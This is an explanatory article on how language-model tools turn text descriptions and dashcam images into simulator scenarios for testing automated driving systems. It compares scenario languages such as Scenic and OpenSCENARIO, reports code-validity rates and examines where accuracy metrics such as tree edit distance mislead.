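# Generating Driving Test Scenarios from Text and Images, and Where Accuracy Is Lost

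## What a driving test scenario contains and how text and images become one

A driving test scenario is a description of a traffic situation precise enough for a computer to simulate. Developers of automated cars use scenarios to test the driving system, the software that steers, accelerates and brakes. In the simulation, the driving system controls one vehicle, called the ego vehicle. Every other road user, whether a car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian, is called an actor. The simulator is the program that supplies the virtual road, moves everything on it and gives the driving system information about the ego vehicle's surroundings.

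Writing scenarios by hand is slow. Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to do much of the work. An engineer supplies a few sentences, and sometimes a photograph taken from a car's dashboard, and a tool produces a scenario that the simulator can run. The tool is only useful if the scenario matches what the engineer meant. If the engineer wanted a car to cut in from the left and the tool put it on the right, the driving system may pass without being tested on the intended situation.

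### Why developers test in simulation

Driving on real roads cannot by itself supply enough evidence that automated cars are safe. *DeepCrashTest* (Bashetty, Ben Amor and Fainekos, 2020) cites a 2016 estimate from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that automated cars would have to drive about ten billion miles to show statistically that they are safer than human drivers. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven just over 200 million miles by August 2026, about 2% of that distance, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). According to *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the RAND result prompted a turn, around 2017, towards testing on selected scenarios, in which developers simulate typical and dangerous situations instead of waiting to meet them on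 the road.

Most road miles are also uneventful, and deliberately creating dangerous situations on the road would be irresponsible. Bashetty and colleagues point out that collecting data on dangerous driving would put the test driver in danger too. Simulation avoids that danger, and Gao, Piccinini and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*, add that it is cheaper than physical testing and lets developers control and repeat the situation exactly.

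Companies usually test in simulation first, then on closed tracks and finally on open roads. Regulators now expect all three. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global technical regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world testing among the manufacturer's duties. Virtual test environments also need validation, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, because several studies cited by Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) in *A Declarative Metamorphic Testing Framework for Autonomous Driving* doubt whether simulated driving reflects real driving. Whether a generated scenario matches the engineer's request is a separate question, since even a perfectly realistic simulator can run the wrong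 scenario.

### What a scenario has to fix

A phrase such as "a busy junction in the rain" leaves nearly every detail unspecified, but a simulator needs a value for each thing it draws or moves. The scenario specification records those values in a structured form. Developers write it in a scenario language, a formal language with a fixed grammar, such as Scenic or OpenSCENARIO.

*SoVAR* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a tool that rebuilds crashes from police reports, sorts a scenario's contents into three layers: the road with its signs and signals, the environmental conditions, and the moving objects. TrafficComposer, the tool presented in *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Tu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), uses almost the same division. The environment consists of weather and time of day. The road part covers the road type (such as an intersection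 or a roundabout), the number of lanes, the signs and the traffic lights. The specification gives each actor a type, a position and a behaviour. A position can be rough, such as "left of the ego vehicle", or it can include a lane index, which is the number of the actor's lane counted from one side of the road.

Unlike a photograph, a scenario describes behaviour over time. Each actor needs a speed and a manoeuvre, and the order of events often matters. A lorry that brakes before the ego vehicle pulls out to overtake creates a different test from one that brakes just afterwards.

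The ego vehicle is the exception, because its specification gives only a starting point and a destination, and the driving system decides how to drive between them. In SoVAR's tests, the other vehicles follow paths the tool has computed, while the ego vehicle can deviate from what the driver did in the original crash. The ego vehicle passes if it reaches its destination without a collision. Guo and colleagues also use each vehicle in a report as the ego vehicle in turn, so a two-car crash yields two tests.

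Not every value in a specification affects every test. The simulator that Guo and colleagues used could not produce realistic laser-scanner data in bad weather, so they sent correct information about the surroundings straight to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving system. A mistake about the weather therefore would not have changed what Apollo perceived. This setup let them test how Apollo predicts, plans and steers, but not how well it perceives.

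### A five-lane road with an orange car

Tu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a developer, Alice, who wants to test a driving system in a particular situation. On a cloudy day, the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of a five-lane road, with an orange car ahead of it and other cars ahead in the left and right lanes. Pedestrians walk on both sides, and the ego vehicle has a green light. This scene is easy to picture, but writing it in Scenic took 114 lines of code.

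The description leaves out several details, including the number of other cars and their distance from the ego vehicle. The middle lane of five has two lanes to its left, so "left lane" could mean either one. The five lanes may not all run in the same direction. Alice could write more, but Tu and colleagues estimate that describing colours, models and exact positions often takes 10 to 20 sentences. Such details can matter a great deal. In the fatal Florida crash of May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky.

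A reference image, usually a single frame from a dashboard camera, supplies much of what is missing. It shows the lane lines, how many cars there are and which lane each is in. It doesn't show motion, and it is less reliable on distance because depth is hard to recover from one camera, a difficulty that Bashetty and colleagues discuss at length.

| | Alice's description | Reference image |
|---|---|---|
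| Environment | Cloudy, daytime | Visible, though a word is more direct |
| Road | Five lanes, green light | Lane lines, state of the light |
| Positions | Orange car ahead, other cars ahead to left and right, pedestrians on both sides | Number of cars, lane of each car, places of the pedestrians |
| Motion | Other cars drive and pedestrians walk, but no speeds | None |

Tu and colleagues tested how much each input contributes by withholding one of them. Over 120 scenarios, TrafficComposer's specifications were 79% accurate from text alone, 52% from images alone and 97% from both. The gap between text alone and both inputs is partly due to the test's design. The researchers kept the descriptions short because an image would accompany them, so each covers only the two or three most relevant actors in scenes that hold between 5 and 21. Longer descriptions would presumably have scored better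 alone. The result still supports having a person write a few lines and taking the remaining details from an image.

The bottom row of the table shows a detail missing from both inputs, the orange car's speed. Alice doesn't state it, and a still image cannot show it. In such cases TrafficComposer picks a random speed between 0 and 30 miles per hour and has the car drive straight on. The speed it picks can greatly change the test, because coming up behind a nearly stationary car is very different for the ego vehicle from following one at 30 miles per hour.

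### From two inputs to a running test

TrafficComposer turns Alice's description and image into a test in six stages. Other tools skip or combine some of them.

1. Read the text. A language model receives the description and fills in the fields of a specification: cloudy, daytime, five lanes, green light, a car in front.
2. Read the image. One vision model finds the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights, and another traces the lines between lanes. Together they give the lane of each actor.
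3. Merge the two readings. If the text and the image both have a car at the same position, the program treats them as one car and combines the details. Where the readings conflict, it follows the text on motion and the image on position.
4. Place the result on a map. The program searches the simulator's road map for a stretch with the right number of lanes and the right signals, then works out a starting point for the ego vehicle and for each actor.
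5. Animate it. Each actor receives a speed and a manoeuvre, from the description if possible and from default values if not.
6. Run the test. The driving system takes control of the ego vehicle, and the testers look for collisions and broken traffic rules.

A multimodal model, meaning a language model that accepts images as well as text, can do the first three stages in one pass.

### Earlier systems

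Researchers were building scenarios from existing records before they had language models. *AC3R* (2019), by Tri Huynh, Alessio Gambi and Gordon Fraser, turned police reports into simulated crashes by analysing the grammar of each sentence and matching its words to a fixed vocabulary of traffic terms. Participants in a large user study judged the simulations accurate. However, *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a review, found AC3R limited to simple cases such as rear-end collisions. When Guo and colleagues ran it on 150 American crash reports, it identified the vehicles' actions correctly in about 44% of cases and their starting lanes in about 25%. The user study and Guo and colleagues' results may both be right, because the participants judged finished simulations rather than individual facts, and a crash can look convincing with a car in the wrong lane. In 2020, Deng and colleagues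 built RMT, which took if-then rules in ordinary English, for example that the ego vehicle should slow by at least 30% if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. It edited photographs of roads to match the rule and compared the driving model's output before and after, without simulating any traffic. DeepCrashTest, from the same year, used dashcam videos of crashes from the internet, but only short clips on straight or curved roads, not at intersections. *Building Critical Testing Scenarios for Autonomous Driving from Real Accidents*, by Zhang and Cai (2023), introduced M-CPS, which picks out each road user in images or video of an accident and rebuilds the scene for a simulator.

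Language models loosened the requirements on the text. *TARGET* (2023) used one to turn traffic rules into scenarios and did not need AC3R's rigid report format, but its scenarios typically had only one vehicle or pedestrian besides the ego vehicle. SoVAR applied GPT-4 to police reports in 2024, and *Txt2Sce* (2025) did similar work with California's reports of accidents involving automated vehicles. *AutoMT* (2025) returned to RMT's approach, using a language model to interpret the traffic rules and a vision-language model for the original scene.

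### How a scenario goes wrong

Three kinds of error matter most in generated scenarios. A road layout error gives Alice four lanes, or a junction without a traffic light. An actor placement error puts the orange car in the next lane, leaves it out, or adds a pedestrian who was never there. A behaviour error makes a car turn when it should go straight, or brake too early.

Any stage can introduce any of these. Police reports, for instance, often describe an action indirectly. An officer might write that a car crossed the double yellow line, and the language model has to infer that it was then driving against traffic. Guo and colleagues traced many of their tool's extraction errors to phrases like this. When the program merges the text and image readings, it can treat the orange car as two cars if the readings put it in different places.

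An error can also arise when every earlier stage was correct. Guo and colleagues give the example of a car turning left into a road. If the tool picks a road twice as wide on the simulator's map and reuses the same path, the car ends up on the wrong side, facing oncoming traffic, and the scenario becomes one of wrong-way driving instead of an ordinary left turn.

Such mistakes are easy to miss because each stage works from the output of the one before. A wrong lane index looks like a right one, and the simulator will run either. Tu and colleagues tested this by corrupting parts of the text reading and, in a separate experiment, by deleting actors that the vision model had found. In both, the final specification became steadily less accurate as they added errors, so the later stages did not correct them.

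Default values also hide errors, because they leave no visible gap where a detail is missing. Guo and colleagues defend them by arguing that a detail missing from an accident report was not crucial to the accident. Bashetty and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that police reports often lack critical information about positions and timing just before the crash. The second view seems safer for details of motion, because a few metres or half a second can decide whether there is a collision.

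One advantage of crash reports is that they record the outcome. Guo and colleagues count a reconstruction as successful only if the vehicles collide at the reported angle and cross no lines illegally on the way. Alice's scene contains no collision, so someone has to compare the result directly with her description and image.

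## Choosing the language in which the scenario is written

Before a tool can process Alice's description, its developers have to choose the language in which the model will write the scenario. A language with a small vocabulary gives the model few ways to make mistakes, but it can't express some details. A richer language can express them, but models write invalid code in it more often. Researchers have mostly used the programming language Scenic, the industry standard OpenSCENARIO, or a small grammar made for the purpose.

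### A small grammar

The small grammar comes from *TARGET*, the tool that turns traffic rules into scenarios. The grammar describes a scene roughly as a driving handbook would, in terms such as rain, an intersection, a stop sign and a car on the left. Its designers deliberately left out coordinates. Tu and colleagues adapted it for TrafficComposer by adding traffic lights, the number of lanes and the lane index, and by dropping the section on how the ego vehicle should behave.

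In this abridged extract, "::=" means "consists of" and an upright bar means "or":

```
Scenario      ::= Environment ; Road_network ; Actors
Road_network  ::= road_type ; traffic_signals ; lane_number
actor         ::= actor_type ; behavior ; position ; lane_idx
position      ::= reference_point ; relative_position
behavior      ::= go_forward | turn_left | static | ...
```

Alice's scene then looks like this, if the lanes count from 0 at the left and each neighbouring lane holds one car:

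```
environment:  {weather: cloudy, time: daytime}
road_network: {road_type: intersection, traffic_light: green_light, lane_number: 5}
ego_vehicle:  {behavior: go_forward, lane_idx: 2}
actors:
  - {type: car, behavior: go_forward, position: front of ego_vehicle, lane_idx: 2}
  - {type: car, behavior: go_forward, position: front of ego_vehicle, lane_idx: 1}
  - {type: car, behavior: go_forward, position: front of ego_vehicle, lane_idx: 3}
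  - {type: pedestrian, behavior: go_forward, position: left of ego_vehicle}
  - {type: pedestrian, behavior: go_forward, position: right of ego_vehicle}
```

Almost every value is a choice from a short list. If a model picks a word outside the list, such as "go straight" where the grammar has "go forward", TARGET prompts it again for the listed word with the closest meaning. If nothing on the list is close, TARGET keeps the model's word. This keeps an unusual traffic sign in the scenario, but the program that builds the simulation must then handle a word that isn't on the list.

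Tu and colleagues preferred this grammar to Scenic and OpenSCENARIO because it is concise and needs less information, which they expected to make a model's output more accurate. They did not test this directly by having the same model write all three languages, but their results are consistent with it. TrafficComposer's accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 97.0% with eight different language models, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, reached 91.1%. The reference image also contributed to this accuracy.

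Alice's specification shows the loss of detail. It omits the orange car's colour because the published grammar has no field for it. "Front" could mean 5 metres or 50. The grammar also has no way to record that the road bends, or to set a trigger condition, which is the event or distance at which an actor must begin a manoeuvre. The specification therefore can't include the rule that the orange car must brake once the ego vehicle comes within 12 metres.

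A model can still make mistakes with a small vocabulary. For example, a model that counted lanes from 1 would give the ego vehicle lane index 3, which is a legal value, but in the specification above it means the lane to the right of the middle.

### Scenic

Scenic is a programming language that looks much like Python. In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe it as probabilistic, meaning that a program defines a range of possible scenes and behaviours and each run draws one of them. The programmer can fix a value, give a range for it or leave it unspecified, and can add constraints that every scene must satisfy.

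The sketch below covers most of Alice's scene. It omits the traffic light and the lines that select a map and simulator. It also adds a braking rule, which Alice did not ask for, to show a trigger condition.

```
behavior BrakeWhenClose():
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior(target_speed=8)
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < 12:
        take SetBrakeAction(1.0)

param weather = 'CloudyNoon'
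wide = Uniform(*filter(lambda g: len(g.lanes) == 5, network.laneGroups))
ego = new Car on wide.lanes[2].centerline
new Car ahead of ego by Range(15, 25),
    with color Color.withBytes([255, 140, 0]),
    with behavior BrakeWhenClose()
new Car at ego offset by -3.5 @ Range(8, 20), with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
new Car at ego offset by 3.5 @ Range(8, 20), with behavior FollowLaneBehavior()
new Pedestrian at ego offset by -11 @ Range(5, 15), with behavior WalkForwardBehavior()
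new Pedestrian at ego offset by 11 @ Range(5, 15), with behavior WalkForwardBehavior()
```

The car is orange again, and it starts 15 to 25 metres ahead of the ego vehicle. It follows its lane at 8 metres per second until the gap falls below 12 metres, then brakes fully. Alice did not specify whether all five lanes run in the same direction. In this program they do, because the lanes in a Scenic lane group all run in one direction.

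Because the distances are ranges, one program yields many different tests. This helps in finding failures but makes checking harder, because a reviewer who watches a single run sees only one set of distances, and another set might not fit the description.

Scenic code can also go wrong in many more ways. A misplaced comma, a misremembered name or a missing quotation mark stops the program. Writing Scenic requires knowing that `ahead of` and `offset by` exist, which behaviours the simulator offers, and how the language represents roads.

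### OpenSCENARIO

OpenSCENARIO is a standard from ASAM, an industry association for automation and measuring systems, and it exists in two forms. The older one is written in XML, a general format for nested data. A storyboard contains acts, acts contain manoeuvres, and manoeuvres contain events, each of which starts when its trigger condition holds. The newer one, version 2, is a compact language of its own. Gamage and Gamage (2026), in *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA*, put a typical scenario at 150 to 300 lines in the XML form and 20 to 50 in the newer one. In version 2, placing Alice's orange car takes three lines:

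```
orange_car.assign_position() with:
    lane(same_as: ego, at: start)
    position(distance: 15m, ahead_of: ego, at: start)
```

However, fewer tools can run the newer form. Many researchers use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, but the usual software for running scenarios on it only partly supported version 2. Gamage and Gamage found that older interpreters stopped with syntax errors when loading the standard's own finished libraries, so they wrote a new compiler, which checks code and translates it into something the simulator can run. They point out that the language-model tools that write OpenSCENARIO depend on a working compiler. A script that follows the standard can therefore still fail because the software running it does not fully support the standard.

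A different difficulty with the XML form is that a scenario usually consists of several files. *SG-CADVLM* (2026) counts a generated scenario as successful only if all three of its files, the scenario file and two descriptions of the road network, are valid and run without manual correction.

### Getting a model to write valid code

Language models learn to program from examples, and Scenic has few. When Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) built the system now usually known as ScenicNL, they knew of fewer than 30 public Scenic programs. The system, described in *Generating Probabilistic Scenario Programs from Natural Language*, turns California's reports of crashes involving automated vehicles into Scenic. Given only a request, the models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, wrote valid code about 1% of the time. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised this to 11%. With constrained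 decoding, which stops a model from producing text that breaks set rules, the rate was 26%.

The full system reached 90% by separating the thinking from the coding:

1. The model plays three crash experts who debate which objects in the report matter.
2. It lists what the report leaves out, such as speeds, and the experts answer with an estimate or a probability distribution. In one example, the cyclist's speed became a normal distribution with a mean of 10.
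3. It writes the program in parts, with similar examples retrieved from a database to guide it.
4. The Scenic compiler checks each part. If a part fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to a set number of times.
5. The system joins the parts and runs the whole program, again returning any errors to the model.

In one case the model chose the right truck from CARLA's catalogue but omitted the quotation marks around its name. The compiler reported an undefined name, and the model corrected the error. Errors like this are the easiest to repair because the message points to the faulty line. It is unclear how much the repair step added to the 90%, since the simpler methods in the comparison had no compiler feedback. The full system was also slow, taking about 110 seconds per program compared with roughly one second for a bare request.

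A later paper, *David vs. Goliath* (Bauerfeind, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how much examples help. It presents the NL2Scenic framework and compares 13 models under 14 ways of prompting, using 146 Scenic programs with matching descriptions, 30 of them kept for testing. With no examples, none of GPT-4o's programs compiled. With three fixed examples 37% did, and with the three stored examples most similar to the request 67% did, so choosing relevant examples helped nearly as much as having examples at all. Adding reasoning steps and Scenic documentation to the similar examples raised this to 87%.

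Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, which anyone can download and run, the similarity of the generated code to the correct code rose with model size at first and then levelled off. Human experts gave the 14-billion-parameter version about 88% of GPT-4o's score. The models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is of little use now, but newer work still finds that retrieved examples help.

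That newer work, *Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), has the model write a program one component at a time: first the map and weather, then the road and relative positions, the ego vehicle, each other actor, and finally the conditions for starting and stopping. Each prompt includes the code written so far, which helps later parts fit earlier ones, and three retrieved fragments for the same type of component. The researchers tested this method on 123 descriptions from American crash data, United Nations vehicle regulations and a CARLA driving competition.

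With Gemini 3 Flash, 76% of the programs ran. Removing the aids one by one showed that they depend on each other. With a bare request, none of the programs ran. With worked examples alone, 4% ran, and with an explanation of Scenic's rules alone, 12% did. Rules and examples together raised this to 47%, adding retrieved code raised it to 60%, and adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 76%. Adding retrieved documentation to all of these lowered it to 57%. Gao and colleagues think documentation is better for explaining concepts than for guiding code.

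Even with all of this, at best 1.6% of the programs written by the open models they tried ran. Those models had 20 to 30 billion parameters, while the model that did well inside TrafficComposer had only 8 billion. This contrast is the best available sign that a small grammar is easier to write in, but the comparison isn't controlled because the descriptions and measures of success differed.

Success rates on one set of descriptions are also a poor guide to success rates on another. When Gao and colleagues ran NL2Scenic on their 123 descriptions, using Gemini 3 Flash, only 16% of its programs ran. Their test was stricter, because a program had to execute in the simulator and not just compile. But NL2Scenic's own test descriptions also came from the same collection as its stored examples, which probably made a good match easier to find.

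### Leaving the code to a fixed program

A developer can avoid most invalid code by not having the model write code. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (Safa, Jiang and Zheng, 2026), GPT-4o mini reads a crash report with its sketch and fills in a form. An ordinary program then inserts the values into a prepared Scenic template. Despite its name, "Extended Scenic" descends from TARGET's small grammar. It adds curved roads, the number of lanes and each vehicle's heading relative to its reference point, such as the same direction or the opposite one. The templates supply what the form lacks, including ranges for speed and starting distance. If the form contains "curve", the template searches for a stretch of road whose heading changes enough.

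Other recent tools divide the work similarly. In *PlannerForge* (2026), the model fills in a fixed set of fields and conventional software handles all the geometry. *AgentDrive* (2026) checks the model's output against a schema that lists the allowed fields and values, and retries a limited number of times if the output doesn't conform. Seceleanu, Fei and Nouri, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, judged it inadequate to generate simulation files directly and built a system that compiles the text into OpenSCENARIO through a structured intermediate step.

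This approach is limited by its templates. Safa and colleagues' published grammar includes cars and trucks but no pedestrians, and the straight roads in their templates have two or four lanes. For Alice's scene, someone would have to program a new actor type and a new template by hand. A model that writes Scenic directly could attempt her scene now, but there is a fair chance that its code wouldn't run.

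### Code that runs but shows the wrong scene

Compiling is a weak test of Scenic code. Bauerfeind and colleagues note that a file containing only comments would pass. Code that compiles may also fail to produce a simulation. They cite earlier work by Xu in which a small model trained specially on Scenic wrote code that compiled 99.9% of the time but produced a simulation only 58.7% of the time, and a tool for turning driving videos into Scenic that failed on 18 of 50 clips. Even a simulation that runs may show something the developer never asked for.

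| System and test | Valid code | Match with the description |
|---|---|---|
| ScenicNL, California crash reports | 90% compiled | 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, judged on easy reports only |
| NL2Scenic with GPT-4o, 30 descriptions | 87% compiled, 70% could start a simulation | 52.8 out of 100, against 93.8 for the reference programs |
| Chat2Scenic, 123 descriptions | 76% ran | 76% for programs that ran, 58% when failures count as zero |
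| Extended Scenic, 50 crash reports | No rate given | 97% to 100% of the form correct, depending on the component |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Bauerfeind and colleagues' score comes from 11 researchers who compared each simulation with a reference version, and it appears to count missing simulations as zero. GPT-4o produced 20 simulations for the 30 descriptions in that study. If the missing ones do count as zero, those 20 averaged about 79, so much of the shortfall came from programs that never ran. Scores were also much lower on hard scenes, where the five rated models had a combined score of 120 out of 500, compared with 337 on easy scenes.

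Higher validity can come with lower correctness. In the same study, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen had the highest compile rate, at 90%, but its simulations often left out important elements or added unrequested ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled only 40% of the time, but its simulations were of high quality, though mostly of easy, static scenes. In ScenicNL's tests, only about 1% of programs were valid when retrieved examples were the only aid, yet experts rated their accuracy at 3.9 out of 5, close to the full system's 4.1. The model had interpreted the crash mostly correctly but couldn't express it in valid Scenic.

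An average over only the programs that run can also mislead. One open model in Gao and colleagues' comparison has a perfect score for matching the description, but that score is based on the only one of its 123 programs that worked. Their combined figure is harder to inflate because it multiplies the share of programs that ran by the quality of those that did.

In Chat2Scenic's working programs, the weather and time of day matched the description 96% of the time and the road 91%, but the other road users matched only 58% of the time. The compiler helps least with these errors, because the programs still compile and so produce no error message like the one used to fix ScenicNL's missing quotation marks.

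The template approach has a similar problem. Safa and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing the completed form with one that a person filled in, before the templates add default values. If a crash report omits the speed, the program sets it at 10 metres per second. If the direction of the other vehicle is missing, the program assumes that it is oncoming, because that is the most dangerous case. One missing word in the form can therefore turn a scenario with a car ahead in the same lane into a head-on encounter, and the code will still compile.

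## Scoring a generated scenario against what was asked for

A compiler cannot detect a missing car or a wrong lane. Finding such errors requires comparing the generated scenario with a correct specification. Tu and colleagues wrote one for each of 120 scenes and measured how far each tool's output was from it. TrafficComposer's 97% comes from this comparison.

### Tree edit distance and extraction accuracy

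A scenario specification is structured as a tree. The root node is the whole scenario, which branches into nodes for the environment, the road network, the ego vehicle and the actors. These branch further until they end in nodes that hold single values, such as "cloudy". The tree edit distance between two specifications is the smallest number of node insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one into the other. A program computes it by finding the fewest edits needed to match the smallest branches, then using those results to match larger ones.

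Extraction accuracy turns the distance into a percentage:

```
extraction accuracy = 1 − TED(S, G) / N(G)
```

Here S is the generated specification, G is the correct one, TED(S, G) is the tree edit distance between them, and N(G) is the number of nodes in G.

Alice's scene, written earlier in the small grammar, has 60 nodes if every field name and every value counts as a node. The root is 1 node and the environment is 5 (its own node, two field names and two values). The road network adds 7, the ego vehicle 5, and the node that holds the list of actors 1. Each of the three cars has four fields, so it takes 9 nodes, and each of the two pedestrians has three fields, so it takes 7.

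| Error in Alice's scene | Edits needed | Extraction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Orange car has lane index 1 instead of 2 | 1 | 98.3% |
| Every lane index is one too high | 4 | 93.3% |
| Invented pedestrian ahead of the ego vehicle | 7 | 88.3% |
| Car in the right-hand lane is missing | 9 | 85.0% |
| That car is missing and the invented pedestrian is in its place in the list | 3 | 95.0% |

The specification in the last row has both errors, but a quirk of the measure gives it a score ten percentage points higher than the one that only lacks the car. This happens because the shortest repair is to turn the pedestrian into the missing car, which takes one change and two insertions.

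Field names also inflate the score. Only 25 of Alice's 60 nodes are values, so a tool that got the structure right and every value wrong would still score 58%. The score can also fall below zero, because the formula divides by the size of the correct specification. Nine invented pedestrians in an otherwise correct specification would take 63 deletions to remove and bring the score to −5%.

### The 120 test scenes

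Tu and colleagues took their scenes from first-person driving videos. Some came from dashcam datasets such as CULane, a lane-detection benchmark, and others from 11 scenic drives on YouTube. They grouped the videos by road type and location, then chose representative frames as reference images. The set covers highways and city streets in 9 cities across 7 countries, including night scenes and scenes in which objects partly hide one another.

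The scenes average 7.8 actors each. Tu and colleagues calculated a Vendi score, which estimates how many completely different items would be as varied as the whole set. It was about 22 for their 120 scenes and 17 for TARGET's 98 scenarios. By this estimate, many of the 120 scenes resemble each other. The scenes also come from ordinary drives, so they probably include few emergencies.

The researchers followed a guideline when writing the descriptions, covering the environment first, then the road, then the main actors. The grammar has the same three parts, so a model receives the information in nearly the form it has to return. A developer's own request may be less orderly, which could lower accuracy.

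Two of the researchers then independently wrote the correct specification for each scene, using both the description and the image. A third joined them to settle any differences between their versions.

### How the tools compared

TrafficComposer had the highest score. GPT-4o came second and was the best of six multimodal models that received the description and the image together.

| Tool or model | Input | Extraction accuracy | Margin of error |
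|---|---|---|---|
| TrafficComposer | Text and image | 97.0% | ±1.2 |
| GPT-4o | Text and image | 89.7% | ±5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Text and image | 86.1% | ±4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 | Text and image | 84.1% | ±4.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | Text and image | 80.2% | ±6.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | Text and image | 79.1% | ±6.1 |
| TARGET | Text only | 74.3% | ±1.5 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | Text and image | 72.2% | ±4.2 |

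The comparison with GPT-4o is the most informative because TrafficComposer uses GPT-4o to read the text, so its advantage must come mainly from how it handles the image. Both did well on the weather, the time of day and the road, and the gap came from the vehicles and pedestrians. GPT-4o left out at least one of these in 41 of the 120 scenes, compared with 8 for TrafficComposer. GPT-4o also added some that were not in the image, including pedestrians.

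TARGET's score mostly reflects the fact that it had no image to work from. Tu and colleagues tried to score it fairly by ignoring the parts of the grammar they had added, such as the lane index, so its percentage is calculated from smaller trees than the others.

The margins seem to cover only the variation between three repeated runs. When TrafficComposer used images alone, its margin was zero because its vision models always return the same output for the same image. The margins therefore don't show how much the scores would change with a different set of 120 scenes.

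The multimodal models in the table date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published results for 2026 models on the same scenes. GPT-4o's score is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The nearest later results come from tests with text alone:

- In Chat2Scenic's working programs, as Gao and colleagues found, the other road users matched the description far less often than the road did.
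- *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, used language models to turn collision reports into Scenic programs. Most of the programs followed the language's rules closely, but minor errors remained, especially in complicated spatial relations and behaviours.
- *PlannerForge* delivered 92% to 96% of the cities, road types and vehicle types named in 200 requests. These are much coarser details than the lane of each car.

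These tests differ too much from the 120 scenes to update the 97.0% figure, but they suggest that placing actors and describing their behaviour are still harder for newer models than getting the weather or the road right.

### How close 97% is to correct

Before the two annotators settled their differences, their specifications agreed at 97.7%, with a mean distance of 2.5 nodes. If 2.5 nodes are 2.3% of a specification, the average specification has roughly 110 nodes. The counting method used for Alice's scene gives a similar total. TrafficComposer's format splits an actor's position into two fields, which makes 11 nodes per actor. With 7.8 actors, plus the ego vehicle, the road and the weather, the total is about 111.

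An accuracy of 97.0% therefore leaves about three wrong nodes in each scenario. GPT-4o's 89.7% leaves about 11, the equivalent of one whole actor.

TrafficComposer's 97.0% is its accuracy against the agreed answer, so it can't be compared directly with the 97.7%, which is how closely two people matched each other. If the agreed answer usually matched one of the two annotators where they differed, each of them was on average only about 1.25 nodes away from it, which is an accuracy of 98.9%. By this estimate, TrafficComposer is between two and three times as far from the agreed answer as one careful person.

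Tu and colleagues describe the correct specification as unambiguous once the text and image are combined. The annotators' differences suggest this isn't always true, although some of those differences may have been mistakes.

The average also doesn't show how the errors are spread across scenarios. Tu and colleagues do not report how many scenarios were entirely correct, which is probably what a developer would most want to know. The number is at most 112 of the 120, because TrafficComposer left out an actor in the other 8. It could even be zero, because the average would be the same if every scenario contained errors, with two or three wrong values in nearly all of them. If errors were spread randomly across nodes, about 4% of the scenarios would be entirely correct. The true share is probably higher because errors cluster, with one missing actor accounting for 11 nodes.

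Some later work does score on an all-or-nothing basis. *PlannerForge* can search a database for a scenario that fits a request, and the exact search fails if the model gets any of five fields wrong. The best model scored 88% on this task with a detailed prompt but 18% with a bare request.

### Where the score misleads

Every node has the same weight, whatever its effect on the test. In Alice's scene, one wrong lane index moves the orange car into the next lane, which removes the hazard by leaving the road ahead of the ego vehicle empty, but the score drops by less than two points. If every lane index is one too high, the score drops four times as much, although the cars keep their positions relative to each other and the driving system faces almost the same test.

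The choice of grammar also changes the score. *TrafficAlign* (Tu, Niu and Zhang, 2026) uses a newer version in which one entry can describe a group of actors, such as ten parked cars. If a model counts four cars instead of ten, one node is wrong. In TrafficComposer's grammar, the same mistake leaves out six actors, or about 66 nodes. Percentages from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same scene and the same error.

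A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that Alice gets what she asked for. The grammar omits colour, so a grey car scores as well as an orange one. A specification that leaves out the orange car's speed is still correct, whatever speed TrafficComposer then picks.

The score covers only the specification, which comes before the program chooses a stretch of map or moves any cars. In SoVAR's example, every node in the specification could have been correct even though the left turn became wrong-way driving.

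### Other ways to check a scenario

Researchers have not agreed on a standard measure. Zhou and colleagues found that every earlier review they examined named this as a major obstacle to validating scenarios. They propose three measures of their own, which rate a method's scholarly impact, how easily others can reproduce it and the range of driving conditions it covers, but not whether a scenario matches a request.

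An alternative is to write short programs that each check a single fact about the output. When a user asks *PlannerForge* to reroute a vehicle, the main check is whether the new route ends on the requested road; for a request to add or remove vehicles, it is whether the number of vehicles changed. Developers can write similar checks for timing. These checks need few resources and give a clear answer, but they miss errors their author didn't think of, so a truck added in the wrong lane would still pass the vehicle-count check.

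The best model passed nearly all of PlannerForge's main checks. In a separate test, when the researchers ran all the stages in sequence with the same model, 13% of route changes and 16% of additions and removals failed, mostly because of errors in converting the edited scenario to the traffic simulator's format and back.

People can notice errors that no one wrote a check for. Safa and colleagues had two assessors compare 20 reconstructed crashes with the original reports and rate each as a match, mostly a match, partially a match or no match. For the two road layouts with the best results, more than 80% of the ratings were "match". Unlike extraction accuracy, these ratings cover the finished simulation. However, raters can disagree about what "mostly" means, and, as with AC3R, a crash can look convincing even when a detail is wrong. Raters are also reluctant to give full marks. In Bauerfeind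 and colleagues' expert study, even the reference simulations did not receive them.

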